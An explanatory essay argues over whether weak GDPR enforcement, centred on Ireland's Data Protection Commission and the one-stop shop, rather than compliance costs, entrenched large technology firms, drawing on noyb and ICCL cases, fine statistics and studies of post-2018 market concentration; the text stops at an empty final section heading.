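# The argument that weak enforcement, not the GDPR itself, entrenched big tech

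## The GDPR, its lead-regulator rule and the dispute over who gained

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Economists and politicians often say it backfired because Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, could afford to comply with it and their smaller competitors could not. Two privacy groups, noyb in Vienna and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) in Dublin, argue that the rules are sound but that the authorities have hardly applied them to the largest firms, many of whose cases are handled by Ireland's regulator.

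The groups' best-known advocates are Max Schrems of noyb and Johnny Ryan of the ICCL. Both complain of weak enforcement, but only Ryan builds a full argument about market power from that complaint, so evidence can support Schrems's complaint without settling whether Ryan's argument is right.

### What the law requires and who enforces it

An organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. These include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract, and the organisation's own "legitimate interests" where the person's rights don't outweigh them. Consent must be freely given, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Even with a valid ground, an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, a principle known as purpose limitation. People can demand to see their data, correct them or have them erased, and the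 organisation normally has a month to respond. It must also be able to show that it complies, which in practice means keeping records. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some record-keeping, but the same principles apply to a ten-person start-up as to Google.

Every member state has at least one data protection authority, independent of the government, that enforces the GDPR. The authority can investigate a firm, order it to stop using data in a particular way, and fine it. Anyone can complain to the authority in their own country, and a non-profit body can complain on their behalf, as noyb does.

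For breaches of the basic principles the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the ceiling grows with the firm. Below it, the ceiling stays at €20 million, so a company with €10 million in annual sales faces a theoretical maximum of two years' sales, while Meta's maximum is about two weeks' worth. (The law also requires every fine to be proportionate, so a small firm should expect far less than the ceiling.)

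### Why one authority leads

Under the 1995 directive, an authority could act against a firm only if the firm had an establishment on its territory, and the directive gave the authorities no procedure for working together. A company with offices in ten countries could face ten authorities. The European Commission proposed a one-stop shop instead, in which the authority of the country where a firm has its main EU establishment would supervise it across the EU. The Council of the European Union's *The one-stop-shop mechanism* (2013), a note to national ministers, lists the expected benefits as more consistent application, legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden. It openly describes the principle as an advantage for business.

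Most governments liked the idea of a lead authority, but in autumn 2013 only a few would accept that it should decide alone, including on penalties. According to the note, the others mainly wanted people to be able to get a decision from an authority close to home, even if, for example, they lived in Lisbon and had a complaint about a firm in Dublin. France suggested that the authorities of all the countries concerned decide together.

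The final law mixes the two models. The lead authority runs the case and is the firm's only point of contact, but it must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by binding vote. The local authority can still handle purely local cases.

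Facebook wanted the lead-regulator rule, known as the one-stop shop, which spared firms from dealing with many authorities. During the GDPR negotiations, it argued in *Finding the right path forward for European data protection regulation*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), that it had done what European policymakers hoped for when it gave its Irish headquarters control over EU users' data in 2010. It warned of the consequences if legislators rejected the rule or seriously weakened it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also have their main EU establishments in Ireland (Amazon's is in Luxembourg), so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for most of the companies that people mean by "big tech". The rule therefore made the GDPR's effect on the largest firms depend heavily on one authority.

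### The view that the law itself favours large firms

A former member of the European Parliament set out the rival view in an essay for Silicon Continent, an online publication, after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness had raised similar complaints. The essay's central point is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a firm needs legal advice and new procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. It cites survey estimates of $1.3 million for small companies and up to $70 million for larger ones. The larger firms pay about 54 times more, but Google is many thousands of times the size of a small company, so its burden is slight relative to its revenue.

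The consent requirement adds to large firms' advantage. Google and Facebook gather data from their own users, whom they can easily ask, while a smaller firm often depends on contacts who have never dealt with it. One small Spanish company told the essayist that its database fell from 300,000 business contacts to 15,000 on the day the GDPR began to apply, because it needed explicit consent for the rest. The GDPR also lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and a large legal department can handle the resulting ambiguity and legal risk better than a founder can. The essay also cites studies that found market concentration rose after May 2018, with Google gaining the most.

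Compliance is almost certainly costly. In *Making data protection practicable and legally certain*, a survey by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), 77% of companies said that implementing the GDPR took great or extreme effort. That figure covers firms of all sizes, so it does not by itself show that small firms suffer more. The *Silicon Continent* essay proposes lightening the duties on small firms and cutting back some of the law's principles, including purpose limitation.

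All of this assumes that firms, including the giants, broadly obey the law. The advocates dispute that.

### Who the advocates are

Schrems is an Austrian lawyer who complained about Facebook to the Irish authority in 2011, long before the GDPR. According to the privacy conference CPDP's profile of him, his litigation led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down Safe Harbor and then Privacy Shield, two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. He founded noyb (short for "none of your business"), which filed its first four complaints, about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as soon as the GDPR applied. It argued that a company may not require users to consent to data collection that its service does not need. The group has since filed more than 800 complaints. In October 2026 noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* put the total fines from its legal work at €2 billion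 and its supporting members at 5,400.

The ICCL is a much older body with a wider remit. In *Interview with ICCL*, Ryan and his colleague Kris Shrishak told the European AI Fund that the ICCL had helped to legalise homosexuality, divorce and contraception in Ireland over five decades. Ryan directs Enforce, the ICCL's digital rights unit. He is also a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, and worked in online advertising technology before he became a campaigner.

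Ryan was chief policy officer at Brave, a browser company, before he joined the ICCL in August 2020, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tech sector ‘global figure’ joins ICCL* (2020). Brave competes with Google. In March 2020, while still at Brave, Ryan asked the DPC to act against Google for reusing personal data across its products. Brave's *Formal GDPR complaint against Google’s internal data free-for-all* already contained the economic argument he makes today, that Google carries data from one market into the next to build a "cascading monopoly" and that enforcing purpose limitation would amount to splitting the company by function. Brave stood to gain from this early version of the case for breaking up Google through privacy law, which is a good reason to want independent evidence. Its interest doesn't justify dismissing the argument, though, and Ryan has kept making it for years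 since he left.

### The advocates' answer in four claims

The answer to the compliance-cost view is really a chain of claims, and the links can break separately:

1. The authorities enforced the GDPR weakly against the largest technology firms.
2. The main cause was the one-stop shop, together with the Irish authority that it put in charge.
3. Weak enforcement strengthened those firms' position in their markets.
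4. Full enforcement would weaken that position.

Regulators may have enforced the GDPR weakly without much effect on any company's market share. Even if weak enforcement did affect market share, enforcing the law now might not undo an advantage that took years to build.

Ryan asserts all four. *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025), an op-ed he wrote with Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, blamed "chronic under-enforcement" for entrenching the American giants and leaving European innovators no room to grow. They named Ireland as the country that matters most. They wrote that enforcing purpose limitation alone, the principle that the *Silicon Continent* essay proposes curtailing, "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm". Their evidence is a set of American court documents on how freely Meta moves data among its services.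 If the documents are as they describe, they bear directly on whether Meta broke the rules. The op-ed asserts, but does not demonstrate, that breaking the rules led to market dominance.

The argument about Ireland dates back to at least 2021, when an ICCL report that Ryan co-wrote called the country "the big EU bottleneck". ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that the DPC rejected the report's statistics as inaccurate. In a letter to the EU's justice commissioner, Ryan also argued that start-ups and news publishers would be unable to compete with firms that pooled data internally without restraint.

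Schrems is as firm as Ryan that enforcement is weak. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) complained that authorities had left most of its cases undecided. It treated even Meta's €1.2 billion fine of that year as a symptom of weak enforcement, because the case had taken more than ten years. But Schrems disagrees with Ryan about the cause. He said that companies know Ireland as the "go to" jurisdiction for non-enforcement, but that there are problems "in basically all Member States". In Poland, according to noyb, complainants have to travel to Warsaw and photograph their own case file with a phone. If Schrems is right, moving the big cases out of Dublin would help less than Ryan's argument implies.

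Schrems claims much less about market power than Ryan does. He told the news agency AFP, in The Local's *Cookie fight* (2023), that the technology giants make 10 to 20 times more money by breaking the law, even if they pay the maximum fine. This is a claim about profits, and the article gives no calculation to support it. It also fits poorly with the idea that the rules are sound and only their application failed. If the ratio is anywhere near right, the legal maximum for fines is too low to deter, and authorities would have to rely on orders to stop using the data. In noyb's statement of the same year, Schrems came a little closer to an argument about competition. He said that aggressive companies had carried on as before and that it was mainly the already reasonable ones that invested in compliance. This suggests that lax enforcement gives companies that break the law an advantage over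 rivals that obey it, but Schrems did not say so, and the advantage would apply to small law-breakers as well as large ones.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Schrems said in noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the changes "will only increase market concentration". He was talking about changes to the text of the law, which he expected to create loopholes that only large corporations and big law firms could exploit, more legal uncertainty and more expensive legal advice. That is close to the compliance-cost argument. He did not say that failing to apply the rules also helps big tech, though that seems a fair inference from his claim that loosening them would.

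He also does not predict a break-up. In June 2018 he told the Irish Times columnist Karlin Lillington, in *Cultural change on privacy needed if GDPR is to work*, that a law-abiding Facebook would still show advertisements but would not track individual users to target them. By 2023 he was saying that matters would improve only when large companies changed their business models and stopped being so "crazy profitable". Lower profits might loosen a firm's hold on its market, but they might not, because its advertising rivals would have to give up the same kinds of data.

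Schrems accepts part of the opposing argument. In the 2018 interview he said that the GDPR was needlessly hard on small companies because big industry's lobbying for "flexibility" had left them unsure what they had to do. He thought a maximum fine of €100,000 made more sense for them than €20 million. In March 2025 he and Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament who helped to shape the GDPR, discussed a three-tier version of the law. Small firms would have less to document and would not need a data protection officer, while companies whose business depends on personal data would have different obligations, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels*. *Leading EU lawmaker calls to reform GDPR with tiered approach* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Schrems supported the focus on large technology companies but thought the plan needed more work. So the claim that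 weak enforcement, not the GDPR itself, entrenched big tech describes Ryan's view much better than Schrems's.

The two explanations can also both be true. A law can cost small firms proportionally more than large ones, and the authorities can also fail to enforce it against the large ones. Either would favor large firms, so a rise in Google's share after May 2018 is consistent with both. Telling them apart requires at least examining what the authorities did about the largest firms and how long they took.

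## How cases against large technology firms stall in Ireland

A complaint about Meta or Google passes through nine stages before the firm pays anything. Most of the delay has come during the lead authority's inquiry and the court appeals that follow its decision. Other regulators have little influence over either stage.

### From complaint to payment

1. The user, or a group such as noyb, complains to the authority in the user's country. The authority may reject the complaint or let it lie, in which case the user can sue the authority in a national court.
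2. The home authority passes the case to the lead authority. Regulators sometimes have to settle first which of them leads.
3. The lead authority investigates. It decides how much of the complaint to examine, and the GDPR sets it no deadline. The DPC can also seek an amicable resolution, an agreement between the parties that closes the complaint without a ruling on whether the firm broke the law.
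4. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision. Until it does, they have nothing to object to.
5. The other authorities have four weeks to object. If none does, the draft binds them all.
6. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB votes, normally by a two-thirds majority. It can overrule the lead authority on whether the firm broke the law and tell it to raise the fine.
7. The lead authority issues the final decision within a month and sets the exact amount.
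8. The firm can appeal in the lead authority's national courts and, where the EDPB has voted, in the EU courts as well.
9. In Ireland, a court has to confirm the fine before the firm owes it.

Ryan (2023), in *5 years*, the ICCL's report for the GDPR's fifth anniversary, complained that other authorities can intervene only when the lead authority delivers a draft. This is mostly true, but the GDPR's urgency procedure lets another authority act on its own territory for up to three months. Norway used it against Meta's advertising in 2023, though a three-month national measure is a poor substitute for an EU-wide ruling.

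### noyb's complaint about Meta's advertising

At midnight on 25 May 2018, as the GDPR began to apply, Facebook changed its legal ground for personalised advertising from users' consent to contract. It argued that advertising was part of the service it owed users under its terms and conditions, so it needed their data to perform that contract. noyb called this a bypass of the consent rule. It complained the same day to the Austrian authority on behalf of one user, according to a court judgment in the legal database Lexploria, and filed a parallel complaint about Instagram for a Belgian user.

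Both cases went to Dublin. The DPC issued its draft decision on Facebook more than three years later, on 6 October 2021, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The DPC accepted Facebook's main argument, that it could rely on the contract, and found only that Facebook had not explained the arrangement clearly enough.

Authorities from ten countries objected. On 5 December 2022 the EDPB ruled that advertising was not a core element of the service and that Meta had therefore used the data unlawfully. The EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023) records that it told the DPC to reverse its finding, order Meta to comply within three months and impose much higher fines. The DPC adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022. It had raised the fines for WhatsApp in a similar way the year before, GRC World Forums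 reported.

| Case | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, 2022 | up to €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, 2022 | up to €23 million | €180 million |

For Facebook and Instagram together, the total rose from at most €59 million to €390 million, or between six and seven times. (noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023) announced a rise of "more than tenfold", but that compares the draft for Facebook alone with the final total for both services.)

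The DPC still had some discretion. noyb's *Meta Advertising Ban* (2023) pointed out that the DPC attributed €150 million of the Facebook fine to poor transparency and only €60 million to the lack of any legal ground. The DPC also said it could not estimate what Meta had gained from the infringement, although the EDPB had told it to take the gains into account. noyb's *Irish Data Protection Authority gives € 3.97 billion present to Meta* (2023) objected that the DPC could have demanded the figures from the company.

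The case took four years and seven months from complaint to final decision. Nearly three-quarters of that time passed before the DPC produced a draft. The objections and the EDPB's ruling took another 14 months, and the final decision followed less than four weeks later. The content of the draft matters at least as much as the delay, because a faster DPC would apparently have approved Meta's practice sooner, and only the objections from other countries prevented that approval.

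The dispute continued after the final decision because Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's ruling. The action was still pending in February 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### The Google location case

On 27 November 2018, seven consumer organisations complained to their national authorities that Google used deceptive design to make people leave location tracking on. Their umbrella body, BEUC, described what happened next in *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* (2020). The authorities took until July 2019 to confirm Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as the lead authority. In February 2020 the DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative, separate from the complaints. The consumer groups were not parties to that inquiry, but the DPC said its outcome would inform the decision on their complaints.

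The DPC fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026, nearly eight years after the complaints. It found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and kept it too long in two of the three features it examined, and had failed to be transparent about any of the three. The inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026), so the newest conduct in the case was more than six years old. The DPC gave Google six months to comply.

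BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, welcomed the ruling but said that "late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement at all", as quoted in BEUC's *Every Step You Take*. Google had challenged the fine in court by 9 November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

### How the ICCL counts Irish decisions

Two cases are too few to show how the DPC usually performs. The ICCL tried twice to measure this, but both of its headline percentages are based on a handful of decisions.

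ICCL's *Europe’s enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 98% of the 164 major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, which means the DPC had resolved three or four. *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback* (2025), from the campaign network European Digital Rights, counted four decisions in the 196 cases that the DPC led as of 2021. That also leaves about 98% unresolved. However, this percentage counts a complaint from the previous month the same as one from 2018, and even a quick regulator would have had some of those cases open.

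The ICCL's *Europe's Wild West* (2021) reported that Spain had produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland on a smaller budget. The gap looks much smaller in Ryan's 2023 report, which counts final cross-border decisions made after an investigation. By that count, Spain had ten and Ireland eight, while Germany had 60 and France 54.

For that report, Ryan took the final cross-border decisions in the EDPB's public register from May 2018 to November 2022 and excluded amicable resolutions. That left five Irish decisions, and he added three from January 2023 that were not yet in the register. Six of the eight had gone to a binding EDPB vote, so he reported that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Irish decisions.

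Two weeks later the EDPB told the ICCL that it had reclassified one more decision. An update to *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) therefore lowered the ICCL's figure by eight points to 67%, which fits six out of nine. Ryan had also written that the share would be 88% without the three added decisions, but no number of the remaining five decisions gives 88%.

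Another weakness of the method is that it counts every decision that went to a vote as overruled, whether the EDPB reversed the main finding or changed only part of the ruling. Still, only one other country had ever had a decision overruled, and only once. Part of that difference probably comes from the cases themselves, since a draft about Facebook affects users in every member state and gives other authorities more reason to object than a draft about a local retailer. But the company's importance doesn't explain why, in the Meta case, the other authorities objected to a finding that the EDPB also considered wrong.

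The DPC's own numbers look better because they include complaints closed by amicable resolution. These made up 83% of the cross-border complaints it had concluded by September 2022, according to DPC statistics that Ryan cites. A settlement may be enough for someone whose old account a company refused to delete, but it does not help other users with the same problem, and it produces no finding that the company broke the law. Eight companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints to Ireland, and Ryan argues that settling with repeat offenders contravenes the EDPB's guidelines. EDRi adds that the DPC often treats a complaint as withdrawn unless the complainant explicitly objects.

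### Is Ireland the cause?

The best evidence against Ireland comes from noyb's first four complaints. Those about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went to the DPC. Google's Irish office did not yet count as its main establishment, so the French authority could act alone on the fourth. It fined Google €50 million in 2019, while the DPC did not decide the similar complaints about Facebook and Instagram until the end of 2022.

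France isn't always quick, though. noyb's list of fines from its complaints shows that the French authority took four and a half years to fine Criteo, a French advertising company, which is about as long as the DPC spent on its Facebook case. The French authority took almost six years to fine the publisher Condé Nast over a cookie banner. The Dutch authority spent nearly six years on a case about Netflix's answers to requests for personal data, and Norway's authority fined Microsoft's advertising subsidiary Xandr in October 2026 on a complaint from 2020.

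Data protection authorities across Europe rarely issue fines. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Ireland's share was 0.26%, well below the average but above France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%, while Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84%. These shares mix complaints about unanswered emails with investigations of Meta, so they provide little evidence of how an authority treats the largest firms, but they make it hard to argue that Ireland is uniquely reluctant to fine. By 2023, authorities across Europe had reached a legal finding in only 3.9% of noyb's own cases.

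Ireland ranks first by the amount of its fines, which averaged €476 million a year from 2018 to 2023, nearly four times as much as Luxembourg in second place. noyb dismisses this because its own two largest cases against Meta produced almost €1.6 billion of the total, and only after the EDPB intervened. "If you take away this sum, there's not much left", it wrote. But that average amounts to about €2.9 billion over six years, so roughly €1.3 billion remains without those two cases.

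The DPC has argued that it cannot rush complex cases that set the first interpretations of a new law, and that it lacks the money and staff it needs. *GDPR complaints system is an unfair burden on Ireland*, a column in The Irish Times, finds some merit in the first argument and agrees with the second, but still compares the DPC's pace to a "go-slow protest".

Ryan disputes the point about money. In 2021 the ICCL described Europe's authorities as underfunded. But by 2023 Ireland's budget was among the five largest, and he concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the main problem. That ranking doesn't settle the question, because few other authorities supervise even one company of Google's size, and Ireland's supervises five. The Dutch authority, which noyb cites, is better evidence because its budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines.

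Others suspect a conflict of interest. Almost half of Ireland's corporate tax revenue reportedly comes from three companies, presumably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, according to *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org (Rudl, 2026). This gives the Irish government a motive to keep such firms happy, but it isn't evidence that the motive affected any decision by the DPC, which is legally independent of the government.

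Ireland's record on the largest firms is poor, but slow cases and rare fines are common across Europe. Ireland's failures matter more because, under the one-stop shop, no other regulator can easily take over its cases. A French delay over Condé Nast affects one publisher's websites, while an Irish delay over Facebook affects its users throughout the EU.

### Why the firms have paid so little

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The total is the DPC's strongest answer to the charge that it does nothing. The DPC is mostly not to blame for the gap, because it cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. By February 2026, companies had challenged all but two of its completed investigations of large technology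 firms, Malaysia's The Star reported in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

The WhatsApp case shows how long this can take. After the DPC fined it €225 million in 2021, WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the EDPB ruling that had led the DPC to increase the fine. The court refused to hear the case in December 2022 because it regarded that ruling as an intermediate step, which WhatsApp could contest only by challenging the DPC's final decision in the Irish courts. WhatsApp appealed, and the Court of Justice decided in its favour on 10 February 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). After more than four years of litigation, the EU courts had settled only whether WhatsApp could sue in the General Court and had not yet considered whether the fine was right.

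According to Newman (2026), in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, the ruling also allowed Meta's challenge to its record €1.2 billion fine to go ahead. So although the EDPB's votes correct weak Irish drafts, they also give the company a second decision to challenge, in a second set of courts.

Appeals can delay changes in conduct as well as payment. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and banned certain data transfers. By June 2026 the regulator was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (*Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, The Irish Times, 2026). A company that earns money from the disputed practice may gain more from postponing such an order than from postponing the fine.

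### Attempts to fix the procedure

The ICCL first turned to the European Commission, asking it in 2021 to sue member states that jeopardised data protection. It then complained to the EU Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to monitor Ireland. In December 2022 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found the Commission's approach appropriate but recommended that it follow every big-tech case in Ireland more closely. A month later the Commission said it would ask all national authorities for a report every two months on their large-scale cases. These reports show the Commission when a case has stalled but don't give it the power to take the case over.

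The ICCL also wanted Ireland to appoint two more commissioners to the DPC, which then had one. It now has three, but the ICCL and other privacy groups argued that choosing the third, Niamh Sweeney, undermined the authority's independence because she is a former Meta lobbyist. Sweeney took office in 2025. She and her two colleagues made the Google location decision together, but that fine does not indicate how she will treat Meta.

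noyb and Schrems have gone to court against the regulators themselves. Schrems needed three rounds of litigation against the DPC to get a decision on Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the case that ended in the €1.2 billion fine. noyb puts the cost of that litigation at more than €10 million. In Sweden, it sued over the authority's inaction on a 2019 complaint about Spotify, and the authority fined the company about €5 million in 2023. Lawsuits like these can force a decision, but hardly any ordinary complainant could afford the Irish one.

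The EU courts have strengthened the EDPB. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, the EDPB had also ordered the DPC to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, which the DPC had left out of its inquiry. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to make it open a new investigation. The General Court dismissed its three actions on 29 January 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC* noted that the ruling was open to appeal. Under the ruling, a lead authority can't keep an issue away from the EDPB by not examining it. But the EDPB can give such an order only after it has received a draft decision, and the dispute over this order had by then lasted two years.

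In late 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure that addresses the time before a draft decision. It gives authorities roughly 12 to 15 months for a cross-border investigation, with an extension for complex cases, and applies from April 2027. When the Commission announced the plan in 2023, Schrems called clear procedural rules "a good idea" but said they had to be comprehensive to fix the problem. By the time the regulation passed, noyb had turned against it because it considered the text too complicated to make cases faster.

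If authorities meet the deadlines, the change could be large. The DPC took more than 40 months to produce its draft on Facebook. But a deadline wouldn't have improved the draft, and under the regulation companies can still spend years in court after the final decision.

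## How unenforced rules could build market power, and what economic studies show

A company can usually keep using the disputed data while its case is before the DPC or the courts. Ryan argues that this harms competition as well as privacy, because a company with many services can use the data from one to win the market for another. Economists have measured how one group of markets changed when the GDPR began to apply, but they counted links between companies and could not see how Google or Meta used data internally.

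### How data from one service could win another market

Ryan made the argument at greatest length with Orla Lynskey, a law scholar at the London School of Economics, in Brave's *Competition issues in digital markets*, a submission to the UK's competition authority. A company might fairly win one market, such as web search, and then use what it learns about people there to target advertising on a second service, such as video. A company that offers only video can't get those data, so it earns less from each viewer even if its product is just as good. Once the first company has won the second market, it adds the new data to its pool and moves on to the next.

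Their main example is Google, which ran more than 80 services and kept their data separate until 2012. It then pooled the data, so that Google Shopping, for instance, could choose advertisements based on what a person did on YouTube. Google had also bought DoubleClick, an advertising technology company that tracked people across other firms' websites. It had promised never to combine DoubleClick's records with data from Gmail, YouTube and other accounts, but did so in June 2016. DoubleClick was active on 8.4 million websites, and a company with a single service would struggle to collect comparable data.

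These dates are a problem for the claim that weak enforcement of the GDPR entrenched Google, because Google pooled the data in both cases before the GDPR applied. Ryan partly answered this in a speech to competition regulators, *Remarks by Johnny Ryan at the CRA "Disrupted Times" Conference in Brussels* (2022), where he pointed out that purpose limitation was already in the 1995 directive. But in that case the failure to enforce it predates the one-stop shop, and weak enforcement since 2018 could have preserved Google's advantage but not created it.

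Ryan and Lynskey attributed dominance to lenient merger control, data-sharing agreements and network effects (people join Facebook because their friends are already there), as well as to weak enforcement. They conceded that whether personal data keep competitors out of a market is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on the quality of a company's data as well as the quantity. In a later article, Ryan and the economist Cristina Caffarra put part of the blame on antitrust regulators. In a much less careful 2025 op-ed, Riekeles and Ryan blamed weak enforcement alone.

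Companies often argue that large amounts of data give them little competitive advantage. Ryan and Lynskey answered that the GDPR allows a company to collect only the data it needs, so a company that calls its data nearly useless will have trouble explaining why it has that data. This is a good legal point, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

### What purpose limitation would change

Facebook once asked users for their phone numbers to make logins more secure, and then also used the numbers to target advertising. Ryan cited this in his speech as a plain breach of purpose limitation. The principle also applies to a photo that someone posts for friends. The company may also want to use the photo to identify other people in it or to infer the user's interests for advertisers. Each is a separate purpose that needs its own legal ground, and if that ground is consent, the company has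 to ask for each one separately.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2022 that whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the purpose they were collected for depends partly on whether the person would reasonably expect it and on how sensitive the data are. If authorities applied this test strictly, a company entering a new market could not use data from its old ones unless its users agreed. Ryan and Lynskey called the likely result a "soft" break-up.

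"Break-up" overstates the remedy, though. The company would keep all its services, cash and engineers, and Facebook's users would still have their friends on Facebook. Users could also agree to let the company pool their data, so the remedy's effect depends on how many refuse. That number depends heavily on how the company asks. The Local cited industry data suggesting that only 3% of internet users approve of cookies, while deceptive design pressures more than 90% into accepting them. A data protection authority might not consider the effect on competition at all. The OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024) notes that such authorities are not necessarily required, or competent, to assess market conditions.

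Ryan's best evidence that Meta ignores purpose limitation comes from a lawsuit in Northern California. In December 2021 a court-appointed official ordered Meta to describe 149 internal data systems and say which parts of the business used them. For each one, Meta's lawyers answered that the company had not previously compiled this information, although it had spent a year reviewing its systems. An engineer testified that even the team responsible for a system might not know every way other teams used it. The ICCL sent the documents to the European Commission and described a "data free-for-all" (ICCL, 2022).

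This is strong evidence of a breach, because the GDPR requires a company to show that it complies, and Meta can hardly do that for purposes it cannot list. It is much weaker evidence of market power. The documents the ICCL describes don't show, for example, that Meta used Instagram data to enter a new market or that a competitor failed as a result. The testimony most relevant to competition is that Meta deliberately limited the identifiers it gave outside developers, to make it hard to merge data from several apps. So Meta knew how to keep data separate, and did so when other companies stood to gain from combining it.

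The same letter urged the Commission to prepare for "structural remedies" against Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms. The ICCL said breaking up Meta might be necessary. This fits poorly with Ryan's later claim that enforcing purpose limitation alone would break it up.

### Does breaking the law pay?

Schrems claims that breaking the law earns technology giants 10 to 20 times more money. The closest thing to a calculation behind this claim is noyb's analysis of the €390 million fine on Meta. Using Meta's published accounts, noyb estimated that the company earned about €72.5 billion from advertising in the EU between mid-2018 and September 2022. That is nearly 17 times the maximum fine of €4.36 billion.

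That ratio falls within Schrems's range, but it compares the fine with revenue, not profit. It also assumes that almost all of Meta's advertisements relied on unlawful targeting and that Meta would have earned nothing from lawful ones. But Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, cite research showing that advertising prices fall by only about half when advertisers cannot identify users by cookies. If Meta's revenue had also halved, the gain from breaking the law would have been about €36 billion, or eight times the maximum fine. (Meta's costs would probably have been similar either way, so most of this would have been profit.)

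The ratio is almost certainly above one, which matters more than its exact value. Breaking the law would have lost Meta money only if unlawful targeting had brought in less than about 6% of its EU advertising revenue.

Delay explains much of the gap, because the legal maximum depends on one year's turnover, while the infringement lasted about four and a half years. If the DPC had decided the case within a year, Meta's EU advertising revenue over that time would have been about four times the maximum fine. If half of that revenue would have survived without targeting, Meta's gain would have been about twice the maximum. The EDPB had told the DPC to impose a fine larger than Meta's gains, but on these figures the legal maximum made that impossible.

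noyb's calculation covers only Meta, and it doesn't show that the money strengthened Meta's position in any market. It does make one route plausible. If a company that breaks the law earns twice as much per advertisement as one that obeys it, it can spend more on its product or on buying competitors.

### How concentration changed in 2018

In a 2023 study in *Management Science*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined web technology vendors, which supply services such as advertising, analytics and hosting to other firms' websites. They chose more than 27,000 websites from the most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Between late May and December 2018, their software opened each homepage up to 14 times through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors the page contacted.

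They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 links to websites. Their HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Websites then cut 20 links, which leaves the vendors with 48, 24 and 8. All three have lost customers, but their shares are now 60%, 30% and 10%, and the HHI has risen to 4,600.

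Within a week of the GDPR's application in May 2018, the average website had cut its number of vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three-quarters of that drop came in the first few days. Google and Facebook lost customers too, and the share of websites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%. But smaller vendors lost proportionally more, so concentration rose.

| HHI | Before | One week after | End of 2018 |
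|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| All except Google and Facebook | 46 | 43 | 46 |

By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated across the same set of websites. The overall figures are low because they are calculated as if every vendor, from advertising exchanges to font suppliers, were in one market. In audience measurement alone, which Google Analytics dominates, the HHI was already above 4,000 before the GDPR applied.

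Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, reached a similar result with different data. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months afterwards. Again every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, and its share rose in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites changed the most. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in cookies from outside vendors, while Johnson and colleagues found a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Peukert and colleagues recorded what a visitor from the United States would see, which may explain part of the difference. They also had more data from before the GDPR, which makes it easier to separate the law's effect from existing trends, but Johnson and colleagues observed the pages that the law was meant to change.

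### What the rise and fall imply

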